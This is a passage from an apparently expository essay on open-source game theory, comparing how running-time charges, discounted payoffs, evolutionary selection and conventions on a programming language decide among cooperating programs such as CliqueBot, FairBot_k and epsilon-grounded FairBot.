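CliqueBot has to compare its own text with its opponent's. Against a copy of itself, the 26-character version compares 26 pairs of characters, which adds log₂ 26, or about 5 bits, if each comparison counts as one step. Against DefectBot, whose text is `return D`, it can stop at the eighth character, which adds 3 bits. The eight-state Turing machine described earlier is much slower. Its own description is 320 bits long, and comparing two texts of that length takes it about 205,000 steps, which adds about 18 bits.

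The running time of ε-grounded FairBot depends on the number of nested simulations. Against its own copy, each level ends the chain with probability ε, so the average number of levels is 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, this is 100 levels, or about 7 bits. If each level takes 20 steps, the whole run averages 2,000 steps, or 11 bits. Against DefectBot, it runs at most one simulation.

Two other ways of timing the same chain give similar answers. Averaging the logarithm of the number of levels, instead of taking the logarithm of the average, gives 5.8 bits. The chain ends within 110 levels with probability 2/3, which gives 6.8 bits. But the chain can have any number of levels, so no time limit covers every run, and the charge is infinite under the stricter of Lu and Oliveira's rules. A designer could avoid this by stopping the chain at, say, 1,024 levels, which only about one chain in 30,000 reaches.

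*A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions potentially long running times as a weakness of this program. The problem is much worse for the generalized version by Cooper and colleagues, which works with more than two players. It simulates all players at every earlier level, so the number of simulations at least doubles with each level in a two-player game. The chance of reaching the next level is 1 − ε, so if ε is below 1/2, the number of simulations grows faster than the probability shrinks, and the expected running time is infinite. Most of these simulations are duplicates, though, and if the program stores and reuses each result, two players need only two simulations per level. A chain of 100 levels then needs 200 simulations, for which the charge is about 8 bits. The charge can therefore be infinite or negligible depending on how the program is written.

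FairBot_k searches for a proof. Suppose for simplicity that proofs consist of zeros and ones, and that the program tries all texts in order of length. If the shortest proof has m symbols, the program finds it after at most 2^(m+1) texts, which adds about m bits for running time. If there is no proof, it tries all 2^(k+1) − 1 texts of up to k symbols, which adds about k bits. Checking each text takes more steps, but the logarithm of their number is small compared with k.

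When k is large enough, FairBot_k finds a proof that its own copy cooperates. Critch shows that the shortest proof is at most a constant number of symbols longer than k written in binary. Raising k from a billion to a billion billion therefore adds only about 30 symbols to this bound, since k then takes 60 binary digits instead of 30. Against DefectBot, however, the search always fails, and the same increase in k raises the charge from a billion bits to a billion billion.

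| Program | Time charge against its own copy | Time charge against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | about 5 bits | at most 3 bits |
| ε-grounded FairBot, ε = 0.01 | about 7 bits for the nested runs | at most 1 bit for the nested run |
| FairBot_k | about m bits | about k bits |

### When the charge settles the order

Suppose the designers run each program against its own copy and against DefectBot, then charge it for the slower run. A conditional cooperator has to act differently in these two cases, so the designers have a reason to test both. In Python, CliqueBot's total is then 208 bits for length plus 5 for running time, or 213 bits. ε-grounded FairBot has 36 characters, so its total is 288 + 11 = 299 bits. FairBot_k's total is more than k bits.

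Suppose another designer measures on a machine that can run Python programs with an interpreter of 100,000 bits, the upper end of the estimate for ordinary languages, and a slowdown by a factor of 1,000. The totals for CliqueBot and ε-grounded FairBot are then at most 299 + 100,000 + 10 = 100,309 bits. FairBot_k's total is still more than k bits, because its search has to try about 2ᵏ texts and each takes at least one step. If k is 100,309 or more, FairBot_k comes last on both machines. Critch, Dennis and Russell consider a limit of a billion characters ample, and that is about 10,000 times as large as this threshold.

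The same argument works for any two machines that can simulate each other with a bounded slowdown. The interpreters and slowdowns add a fixed number of bits, and the penalty for a failed search exceeds that number once k is large enough. There was no such guarantee for short programs under plain length.

But the machines must be fixed before k is chosen. Otherwise, someone could build a machine that answers all of FairBot_k's searches from a stored table, which can be finite because FairBot_k cooperates with only finitely many opponents. Similarly, if language B counts `prove` as a single step, then FairBot_k takes only a few steps in B, however large k is. An ordinary machine simulating B by exhaustive search would need about 2ᵏ steps for that one step, so the slowdown would not be bounded.

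Charging for running time also doesn't settle whether CliqueBot or ε-grounded FairBot is simpler, since their time charges differ by only a few bits. In language A, both take 18 bits, so the faster program counts as simpler. If each token that a program uses takes one step, CliqueBot takes three steps against its own copy (`if`, `equal` and `C`). ε-grounded FairBot takes three steps at each level and goes through two levels on average, because ε is one half, so it averages six steps and CliqueBot is faster. But if `equal` takes one step for each of the six tokens it compares, CliqueBot takes eight steps and ε-grounded FairBot is faster.

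### Better provers and other timing rules

The penalty of k bits applies to exhaustive search. If FairBot_k used universal search instead, the time to find a proof would depend on the proof's Kt rather than its length. A repetitive proof might have 3,000 symbols but a Kt of only 200 bits, and the program would find it in very roughly 2²⁰⁰ steps instead of 2³⁰⁰⁰. Universal search doesn't help when there is no proof, because it still has to run to its limit.

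No one knows whether any method can always avoid the exponential search, which is a version of the P versus NP problem. If some method needed only k² steps, a failed search with k equal to a billion would add 60 bits to a program's complexity instead of a billion. FairBot_k could then be simpler than CliqueBot on some machines and more complex on others, as it is when only length counts.

FairBot_k could also look for a proof that the opponent defects, and stop as soon as it found one. This would save most of the time against DefectBot, since there is a short proof that DefectBot defects. But Critch's argument for cooperation between copies would no longer apply directly. It requires the formal system to prove that a program cooperates whenever there is a proof of cooperation. The modified program might find a proof of defection first, and the system would have to prove its own consistency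 to rule this out.

A program can also save time by having its opponent supply the proof. If the rules let players send a proof with their program, the other program only has to check it. Checking a million-symbol proof at one step per symbol adds about 20 bits for running time, and a program that defects when it receives no valid proof never has to search for one. Unlike FairBot_k, though, it would defect against a CooperateBot that came without a proof.

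The result also depends on the timing rule. If designers time programs only against their own copies, the penalty for FairBot_k is about m bits instead of k. Then m would have to be at least 100,309 to guarantee that FairBot_k comes last on the second machine in the example above. Because m grows slowly with k, k would probably have to be astronomically large.

If the charge is the worst case over all possible opponents, it is infinite for ε-grounded FairBot, which simulates its opponent and so might run forever. Even if the opponent just runs ε-grounded FairBot twice, each copy that doesn't end the chain starts two more, and with ε = 0.01 the process has only about a 1 per cent chance of ending. FairBot_k never runs its opponent, so its charge stays near k bits. The order is then CliqueBot, FairBot_k, ε-grounded FairBot, again on both machines if k is large enough.

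If designers average over opponents, the charge depends on whether they average the running times or their logarithms. Suppose one opponent in 1,000 is DefectBot and the rest are easy to deal with. The average time is at least 2ᵏ/1,000, so its logarithm is still about k − 10. If designers average the logarithms, the charge is about k/1,000. When k is a billion, that is still a million bits, more than the 100,000-bit interpreter.

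Designers could also weight time differently by charging |p| + w log₂ t, which is plain length when w = 0. Any positive w leads to the same conclusion about FairBot_k if k is large enough, but a smaller w requires a larger k. With w = 0.001, k would have to be about 100 million in the example above.

### Payoffs that shrink with running time

These measures rank programs before the game and do not change the payoffs. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow 2008) instead multiplies a player's payoff by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps the player's program takes and δ is slightly less than 1. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹² for the computers of the time. A payoff then loses half its value after about 690 billion steps, or 12 minutes on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. A program that never halts earns 0, so Fortnow does not need to restrict the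 language to exclude such programs.

Payoffs must not be negative in this model, because a delay would make a loss smaller. We can add 1 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. Two copies of CliqueBot are still in equilibrium, because each loses only a few hundred-billionths of its payoff by comparing texts, while any other program would get at most 1 against CliqueBot.

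Two copies of FairBot_k are not an equilibrium. Searching all texts of up to 45 bits, fewer than six characters, takes about 70 trillion steps, by which time the payoff is practically zero. The proof FairBot_k needs is surely longer than 45 bits. A player who switches to CooperateBot gets almost 3, because CooperateBot runs quickly and the discount depends only on the player's own running time.

ε-grounded FairBot loses very little by comparison, only a few billionths of its payoff when ε is 0.01. But if we extend the model to programs that toss coins, which Fortnow excludes, its equilibrium fails too. CooperateBot also earns 3 against ε-grounded FairBot and runs faster, so a player gains slightly by switching. Charging for length had the same effect on FairBot_k earlier. Of the three cooperators, only CliqueBot forms an exact equilibrium with its copy.

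Fortnow's own equilibria also rely on comparing texts. Each program contains a random string, and the rest of its text has to match a fixed pattern. If both texts match, the programs combine their strings into a shared random number that neither player could have biased, and use it to choose a pair of actions. If the opponent's text doesn't match, the program simulates the opponent and plays the action that hurts the opponent most.

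Fortnow uses these programs to prove a folk theorem that covers outcomes players can reach only by coordinating their random choices. The theorem requires that each player can earn strictly more than the punishment payoff. Otherwise a player could save time by skipping the comparison without losing anything.

The discount can also create equilibria in games that had none. In one of Fortnow's examples, two players each name a whole number. The higher number wins $100, and a tie splits the money. Without discounting, this game has no equilibrium, because each player can always gain by naming a larger number. With discounting, both players can submit the same program, which checks whether the opponent's text matches its own. If it does, the program outputs 1. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and adds 1 to the opponent's number. A player who deviates gets nothing, either because the other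 number is larger or because the deviating program never halts.

The discount depends on the machine. If a program takes 1,000 times as many steps on another machine, δ¹⁰⁰⁰ replaces δ, and a payoff loses half its value after 690 million of the original steps. This makes no practical difference to CliqueBot, which needs only a few dozen steps. But for a program that takes a billion, the change of machine could determine whether cooperation is worth the running time.

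### Games with costly computation

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) studies a more general kind of game, in which each player chooses a machine and the payoff can depend on how complex every machine is on the input it receives. Complexity can stand for running time, memory, program size or a combination of these. The machines don't read each other's source code, but some of the results are relevant to which cooperators a charge would favour.

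Charging for randomness can remove every equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose each player is charged 1 for using a deterministic machine and 2 for using one that randomizes. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed action does at least as well as randomizing and carries a smaller charge, so neither player randomizes. But if both players choose fixed actions, at least one can gain by switching. Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if there is no charge for randomizing and the players choose from a finite set of deterministic machines. Among the three cooperators, only ε-grounded FairBot randomizes, so it is the only one that a charge for coin tosses would affect.

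A charge for memory can support cooperation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times, tit for tat is normally not an equilibrium, because a player gains by defecting in the last round. But a machine has to count the rounds to know which is last, and counting takes memory. Tit for tat needs no memory if each machine receives the opponent's last move as input. With the payoffs that Halpern and Pass use, defecting in the last of N rounds gains 2δᴺ, where δ now discounts each later round. If δ is 0.9 and there are 50 rounds, the gain is about 0.01, so even a small charge for memory makes tit for tat an equilibrium.

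Halpern and Pass acknowledge that costs can be used to explain too much. For any game and any strategies that a machine can carry out, one can make following those strategies best for each player, whatever the others do, by setting a high enough cost for every alternative. In a program game, a high enough charge for comparing texts would rule out CliqueBot, and one for simulation would rule out ε-grounded FairBot. Designers who choose the charges separately could therefore disagree as much as designers who choose their languages separately.

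## Facts that hold in every language, and agreement on a language by convention

Designers who can't settle which cooperator is simplest can still rely on facts that hold in every language. These facts help a lot if the designers submit FairBot. Designers who submit CliqueBot must all submit the same text, so they need to agree on a language or on the text itself.

### The invariance rule

McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, debate a theory whose predictions seem to depend on the choice of universal machine. Müller's theory, Algorithmic Idealism, describes everything about an observer at one moment as a string of bits x. The chance that the next bit is b is

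P_U(b | x) = P_U(xb) / P_U(x),

where P_U is a version of algorithmic probability on the machine U. Müller regards these chances as objective, but no machine stands out as the right one, and Müller's own random walk through the universal machines had failed to find one.

The theory therefore includes only statements that are true for every universal machine. For example, the probability of another 1 after n 1s approaches 1 as n grows on all of them, but the probability after ten 1s may be 0.9 on one machine and different on another. The machine has to stay fixed while n grows, as in Sterkenburg's point about the order of choice.

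McQueen and Müller present this as the normal practice of algorithmic information theory, whose theorems hold for every universal machine. They also argue that two universal machines disagree much less than two ordinary hypotheses do, because the probabilities the machines assign to any string differ by at most a constant factor. For example, one hypothesis might be that a coin is fair, and another that it lands heads 51 per cent of the time. The probability of 1,000 heads in a row is about 400 million times as high under the second hypothesis as under the first, and this factor keeps growing with each further head.

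The rule's main predictions are for long strings, but nobody has defined how long a string must be. McQueen and Müller compare this to calculations in physics that work when some quantity is small, although "small" has no exact definition. For a text as short as CliqueBot's, the constant factor still matters.

### Facts about cooperators that don't involve length

FairBot_k is simpler than CliqueBot on some universal machines and more complex on others. But most of what a designer wants to know about a cooperator doesn't depend on its length. For example, if FairBot_k's formal system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot_k. Measuring the program's length in C++ instead of Python also doesn't change what it does when it finds a proof.

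Duclaux and colleagues prove the same for CIMCIC. It cooperates only if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. The implication is then true, so whenever CIMCIC cooperates, its opponent does too.

These two results hold for every k, but results about successful searches usually need k to be large enough. For example, FairBot_k cooperates with CooperateBot when k is above some threshold, and Duclaux and colleagues show this without writing out the proof that FairBot_k finds. By Gödel's completeness theorem, their formal system has a proof, of some fixed length N, that CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot_k for all k. Applying this proof to a particular k adds a number of symbols that grows only with the logarithm of k, so the resulting proof fits within the limit k once k is somewhat larger than N. Since N depends on the proof format, it is much safer to claim that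 a threshold exists than to give a specific value such as 3,000.

| Claim | Does it depend on the language that measures length? |
|---|---|
| No opponent exploits FairBot_k, if its formal system is sound | no |
| Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate for large k | no |
| Two CliqueBots with different texts defect against each other | no |
| FairBot_k has a higher total than CliqueBot when designers charge for the slower of two test runs | not for machines fixed in advance, if k is large enough |
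| CliqueBot is the shortest program that no opponent exploits | yes |

All of these claims still depend on the rules of the game, such as whether programs can read each other's source at all.

### Which cooperators work together

Designers want the shortest program only to get programs that cooperate. If different programs cooperate with each other, it doesn't matter which is shortest. Oesterheld examines whether four designs do so: FairBot, CIMCIC, ε-grounded FairBot and a version of PrudentBot that allows for chance. This PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and also that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε, any two of the four cooperate and form a program equilibrium.

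For FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot, the argument again uses Löb's theorem. Let Q be the statement that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot.

1. If Q has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does ε-grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates at once or copies FairBot's action.
3. So if Q has a proof, Q is true. The formal system can establish this from the two programs' code, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves Q.

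FairBot finds the proof of Q and cooperates, and ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates too. The three steps work the same way for every k, so Critch's bounded version of the theorem gives the same result for FairBot_k when k is large.

CIMCIC searches for a proof that if it cooperates, ε-grounded FairBot will too. That proof is step 2 with CIMCIC in FairBot's place, so Löb's theorem isn't needed here.

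Peano arithmetic has no built-in notion of a coin toss, so Oesterheld treats the tosses as an extra input, an endless string of random bits. If ε is 1/8, for example, the program cooperates at once when the first three bits are all 0. A proof about the program then has only two cases, strings that begin with 000 and strings that don't.

The condition on θ matters because ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. When ε is 0.1, it defects against DefectBot with probability 0.9. A PrudentBot with θ = 0.95 can't prove that this probability is at least 0.95, so it defects, and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with it with probability only 0.1. With the payoffs used here, PrudentBot's expected payoff is 0.3 and ε-grounded FairBot's is −0.1, although both could have received 2. The original PrudentBot requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot with certainty, so it never cooperates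 with ε-grounded FairBot. A designer who doesn't know the opponent's ε could set θ to 1/3, which is low enough for every ε up to 2/3, but this PrudentBot would also accept opponents that cooperate with DefectBot most of the time.

Oesterheld mostly sets aside limits on proof length. When proofs are limited to k symbols, FairBot_k and CIMCIC still cooperate for large k, but it is less clear whether PrudentBot does. Duclaux and colleagues find that its outcomes against FairBot_k and CIMCIC depend on the same open question about proof lengths as its outcome against its own copy. To cooperate, PrudentBot has to prove that its opponent's proof search fails against DefectBot. The length of this proof is at least k raised to some fixed positive power, but nobody knows whether it fits within k symbols. If it doesn't, both programs defect.

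Designers who use FairBot_k, CIMCIC or ε-grounded FairBot therefore don't need to agree on a canonical form. Their programs can differ in wording, in the value of ε up to 2/3 and, within reason, in k. The designers can even choose different designs. If ε-grounded FairBot is shortest in one designer's language and FairBot_k is shortest in the other's, they submit different programs and still get 2 each.

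CliqueBot cooperates with none of these programs, and it does need a canonical form. Suppose each designer picks at random from the four designs above and CliqueBot, θ is low enough, and proof limits cause no trouble. If the designers would write CliqueBot differently, their programs cooperate in 16 of the 25 combinations, and each designer's expected payoff is about 1.28. If they would write the same text, their programs cooperate in 17 combinations, and the expected payoff is about 1.36. Without CliqueBot on the list, the expected payoff is 2.

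The equilibrium conditions don't rule out CliqueBot, because two copies of it are in equilibrium. Designers would have to avoid it because it isn't robust, and Oesterheld told Filan that nobody has turned robustness into a formal solution concept. A game theorist who saw the work by Cooper and colleagues at a conference found this omission strange. The usual informal idea is that a program should respond to what its opponent does, not to how the opponent's source code is written. Designers would still have to arrive at this idea independently, but they wouldn't have to arrive at the same program.

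### Selection by payoff

Another way to choose among programs is to let the ones with higher payoffs become more common. Duclaux and colleagues do this, without rewarding programs for being short, using the library of eight programs whose equilibria they computed. The library contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, TitForTatBot, FairBot_k and CupodBot_k, as well as DBot and EBot, which exploit CooperateBot, and OBot, which exploits TitForTatBot.

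The experiment imagines a large population whose members each use one of the eight programs and meet at random. If program i has share xᵢ of the population, its share changes at the rate

xᵢ × (average payoff of program i − average payoff of the population).

Programs that do better than average spread, and the others decline. Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting populations at random, with every possible mixture equally likely. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation, with FairBot_k present every time.

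| Programs left at the end | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot, FairBot_k and TitForTatBot | 955 |
| FairBot_k and TitForTatBot | 30 |
| FairBot_k alone | 8 |
| CooperateBot and FairBot_k | 7 |

The payoffs explain why FairBot_k must be present. Let c, t and f be the final shares of CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and FairBot_k. All three cooperate with one another, so each earns 2. DefectBot would earn 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from the other two, so it stays out only if 3c ≤ 2. OBot would earn 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and nothing from FairBot_k, so it stays out only if 2c + 3t ≤ 2. Without FairBot_k, c + t would be 1, and OBot would stay out only if t were 0. But then c would be 1, and DefectBot could enter. The two conditions also give FairBot_k's minimum share of 1/9 in the equilibria described earlier, reached at c = 2/3 and t = 2/9. In the simulations, FairBot_k's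 final share was never below 15 per cent.

Duclaux and colleagues chose the library themselves, and they state that the results depend on it. They repeated the experiment with three other libraries.

| Library | Populations that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|
| The eight programs without CupodBot_k | 100% |
| The eight programs | 100% |
| With DupocTrollBot and CupodTrollBot added | 97.5% |
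| With CIMCIC and its transpose added as well | 100% |

DupocTrollBot defects only against FairBot_k's exact source code. DefectBot therefore earns 3 from DupocTrollBot while FairBot_k earns nothing, and in some runs this made FairBot_k very rare. Among DefectBots and OBots, FairBot_k gains only when it meets a copy of itself, so it recovers extremely slowly. In 23 runs the population was still at full defection when the simulation stopped. CIMCIC solves this problem because it acts like FairBot_k against all eight original programs but has different source code, so DupocTrollBot cooperates with it. In the largest library, CIMCIC survived alongside FairBot_k in every run.

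FairBot_k's outcomes against DBot and EBot depend on whether the necessary proofs fit within the length limit, which is an open question. The results above assume that they don't. If they do, then with the original library 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation, and the other 41 are still at full defection at the end.

None of the libraries contains CliqueBot, and adding it would change the outcome. In a population made up almost entirely of one CliqueBot, it earns nearly 2 and every other program earns about 0 or less, so CliqueBot would take over and FairBot_k would disappear. Which version of CliqueBot took over would depend on the starting shares. If 60 per cent of a population used one version and 40 per cent another, the first would earn 1.2 and the second 0.8, and the first would spread until it was the only one left. If the starting shares were reversed, the second would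 win.

The library of programs also affects the starting populations. Each of the eight programs has an average starting share of 1/8. If the library contained two copies of DefectBot that differed only by a comment, defectors would start with an average share of 2/9. Selection by payoff therefore still depends on someone's choice of library, even though it doesn't require choosing a language for measuring length.

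### Choosing a language as a coordination game

Suppose two designers have each decided to submit the shortest CliqueBot. They know four languages, each of which has a unique shortest CliqueBot, and the four texts all differ. If each designer independently picks a language uniformly at random, their choices match one time in four. When they match, each designer gets 2. Otherwise both programs defect and each gets 0. Each designer therefore expects 0.5, compared with the 2 they would get by agreeing on a language beforehand.

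Choosing a language is therefore itself a game, in which both designers get 2 if they match and 0 if they don't. Any language is an equilibrium if both choose it. Choosing at random is also an equilibrium, because if one designer picks all four languages equally often, every choice gives the other an expected payoff of 0.5. As with the CliqueBots, the equilibrium conditions don't single out an answer. But matching is now easier, because the designers have to agree on one of four languages instead of one of 141 trillion comments.

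Even a slight reason to expect one language can be enough for two designers to agree on it. Suppose each designer thinks the other will pick Python with probability 0.3 and each of the other three languages with equal probability. Python gives an expected payoff of 0.6 and any other language about 0.47, so the best reply is to pick Python every time. If both designers reason this way, each gets 2.

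Game theorists call an option that stands out in this way a focal point, a concept Thomas Schelling introduced in 1960. In a survey of the subject, Janssen separates work on how players use differences between the descriptions of their options from work on how players adapt over time.

In a standard example, two friends lose each other in New York and have to guess where to meet. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) points out that such problems rely on labels whose meaning the players already share. The names of the options don't help players who have no shared context.

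Designers of cooperators know the same languages by name, but their field gives them little reason to expect one another to choose a particular one, since work in it uses at least six notations. The cooperators described so far include programs in BASIC, recursion theory, Python and Lean. Oesterheld mentions a version of ε-grounded FairBot in a dialect of Lisp, and Filan describes a tournament on the forecasting site Manifold in which all the entries were in JavaScript.

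Descriptions can help even when no name stands out. In *Focal Points in Framed Games*, Casajus gives each option a label with several attributes, which represents how a player perceives it. A requirement called language invariance limits how a solution may use the labels. It is similar to an older rule that solutions shouldn't depend on how one names the parts of a game. An option can still stand out by being different from the rest, as one blue ball does among three red ones, whatever the colours are called.

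Suppose exactly one of the four languages has a built-in command for printing a program's own source, and each designer notices this with probability 0.6 and otherwise picks at random. A designer who notices should choose that language, because it gives a 70 per cent chance of a match (60 per cent from the other designer also noticing, plus a quarter of the remaining 40 per cent from a random pick). Any other language gives 10 per cent. Before either designer has looked, the chance of a match is 52 per cent, so each expects a payoff of 1.04, about twice as much as when nothing stands out. But another language might be the only one without semicolons. If one designer notices the command and the other notices the missing semicolons, they choose different languages for equally good reasons.

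Designers who play repeatedly can use earlier rounds to coordinate. Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, analyse repeated coordination games in which players use precedents as focal points. Suppose our two designers choose different languages in the first round and see each other's choice. Those two languages now stand out from the other two, and each designer can toss a coin between them in every later round until they match. Counting the times they match in the first round, this takes 2.5 rounds on average, compared with 4 if they keep choosing at random among all four languages. Once they match, they can stay with that language. A one-shot game has no earlier rounds, but programs that other people have published might serve as precedents.

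### Averaging over languages

The designers might try to avoid choosing by using all the languages at once. They could give each language a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and rank programs by the weighted average of their algorithmic probabilities:

P(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + w₃P₃(x) + w₄P₄(x).

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove that such an average equals the algorithmic probability of some universal machine on every string except the empty one. Earlier work had shown that the two agree up to a constant factor.

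When the weights are powers of one half, each language needs only one code. With weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, for example, the machine runs the first language after reading 0, the second after 10, the third after 110 and the fourth after 111. Random coin tosses select the languages with exactly these probabilities, so the machine's algorithmic probability is the weighted average of theirs. For other weights, Wood and colleagues give a language several codes whose probabilities add up to its weight.

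Averaging therefore replaces the choice of a language with the choice of weights. Of the two invented languages, CliqueBot takes 18 bits in A and FairBot_k takes 18 in B, but each is much longer in the other language. If we treat these lengths as the complexities of two candidates and count only the shortest program for each, CliqueBot's average is almost exactly 2⁻¹⁸ times the weight of A, and FairBot_k's is almost exactly 2⁻¹⁸ times the weight of B. CliqueBot therefore ranks above FairBot_k if A has 51 per cent of the weight, and below it if A has 49 per cent.

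ε-grounded FairBot takes 18 bits in both languages, so it comes first whatever the weights are. But this depends on which languages are on the list. Suppose the designers add a third language in which CliqueBot takes 12 bits and the other two programs take far more, and divide the rest of the weight equally between A and B. CliqueBot then comes first as soon as the third language has more than 1/129 of the weight, because each bit saved doubles a program's probability.

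Agreeing on a fixed list of what to average over doesn't remove the choice of reference machine either. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) shows that, given any standard list of all the probability assignments a machine can approximate from below, suitable weights produce the algorithmic probability of any universal machine. A designer who prefers a contrived machine can therefore accept the common list and still get that machine's ranking by choosing the weights.

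Giving equal weight to every language on a short list still requires designers to choose what counts as one language. If one designer lists C and C++ separately and the other treats them as a single language, their equal weights will differ. Designers also have more to agree on when they need a list and a set of weights than when they need only one language.

### Agreeing on one language

Two designers can coordinate on a program by agreeing on a language. If both measure length in Python, "the shortest CliqueBot" refers to the same text, or the same set of tied texts, for both. The agreement needs no enforcement, because a designer who expects the other to keep it would only lose by submitting a different text. They also have to agree on the properties the program must have and on how to break ties, and both have to find the shortest program.

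Tournament organizers make such choices for the players. The rules of the Manifold tournament fixed the language, a maximum number of characters and a time limit. Filan recalls that many entrants added their own convention of cooperating with any program whose source contained a string that meant "I will cooperate with you". This convention is easy to abuse, because a program can contain the string and defect anyway. Oesterheld remembers that the winner of an earlier tournament did something like this. CliqueBot is safe from this trick because it compares the other program's entire source with its own.

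Designers who can talk to each other could also agree directly on a program instead of a language. This is more reliable than agreeing to look for the shortest program, since they don't have to prove that a program is minimal or risk missing a shorter one. *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions* (2017) excludes communication because players with the same interests could then simply agree on a winning combination, which would make coordination trivial.

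Agreeing on a language is more useful than agreeing on a program when the designers don't yet know which games they will play. A program for the Prisoner's Dilemma is no use in another game, whereas "the shortest program in Python with these properties" can apply to many games. *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions* assumes that the players have had no contact before they see the game, which rules out even an agreement on a language.

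Either way, the result is a convention. If the designers had agreed on Lean instead of Python, they would have submitted a different CliqueBot, which would have been no less correct and earned them the same 2. A convention works only among people who share it. Suppose half of all designers follow a Python convention, half follow a Lean convention, and they are paired at random. Their CliqueBots match half the time, so each designer expects a payoff of 1. If they all submitted FairBots with large enough limits and compatible formal systems, each would expect 2, even if the two communities wrote different versions.
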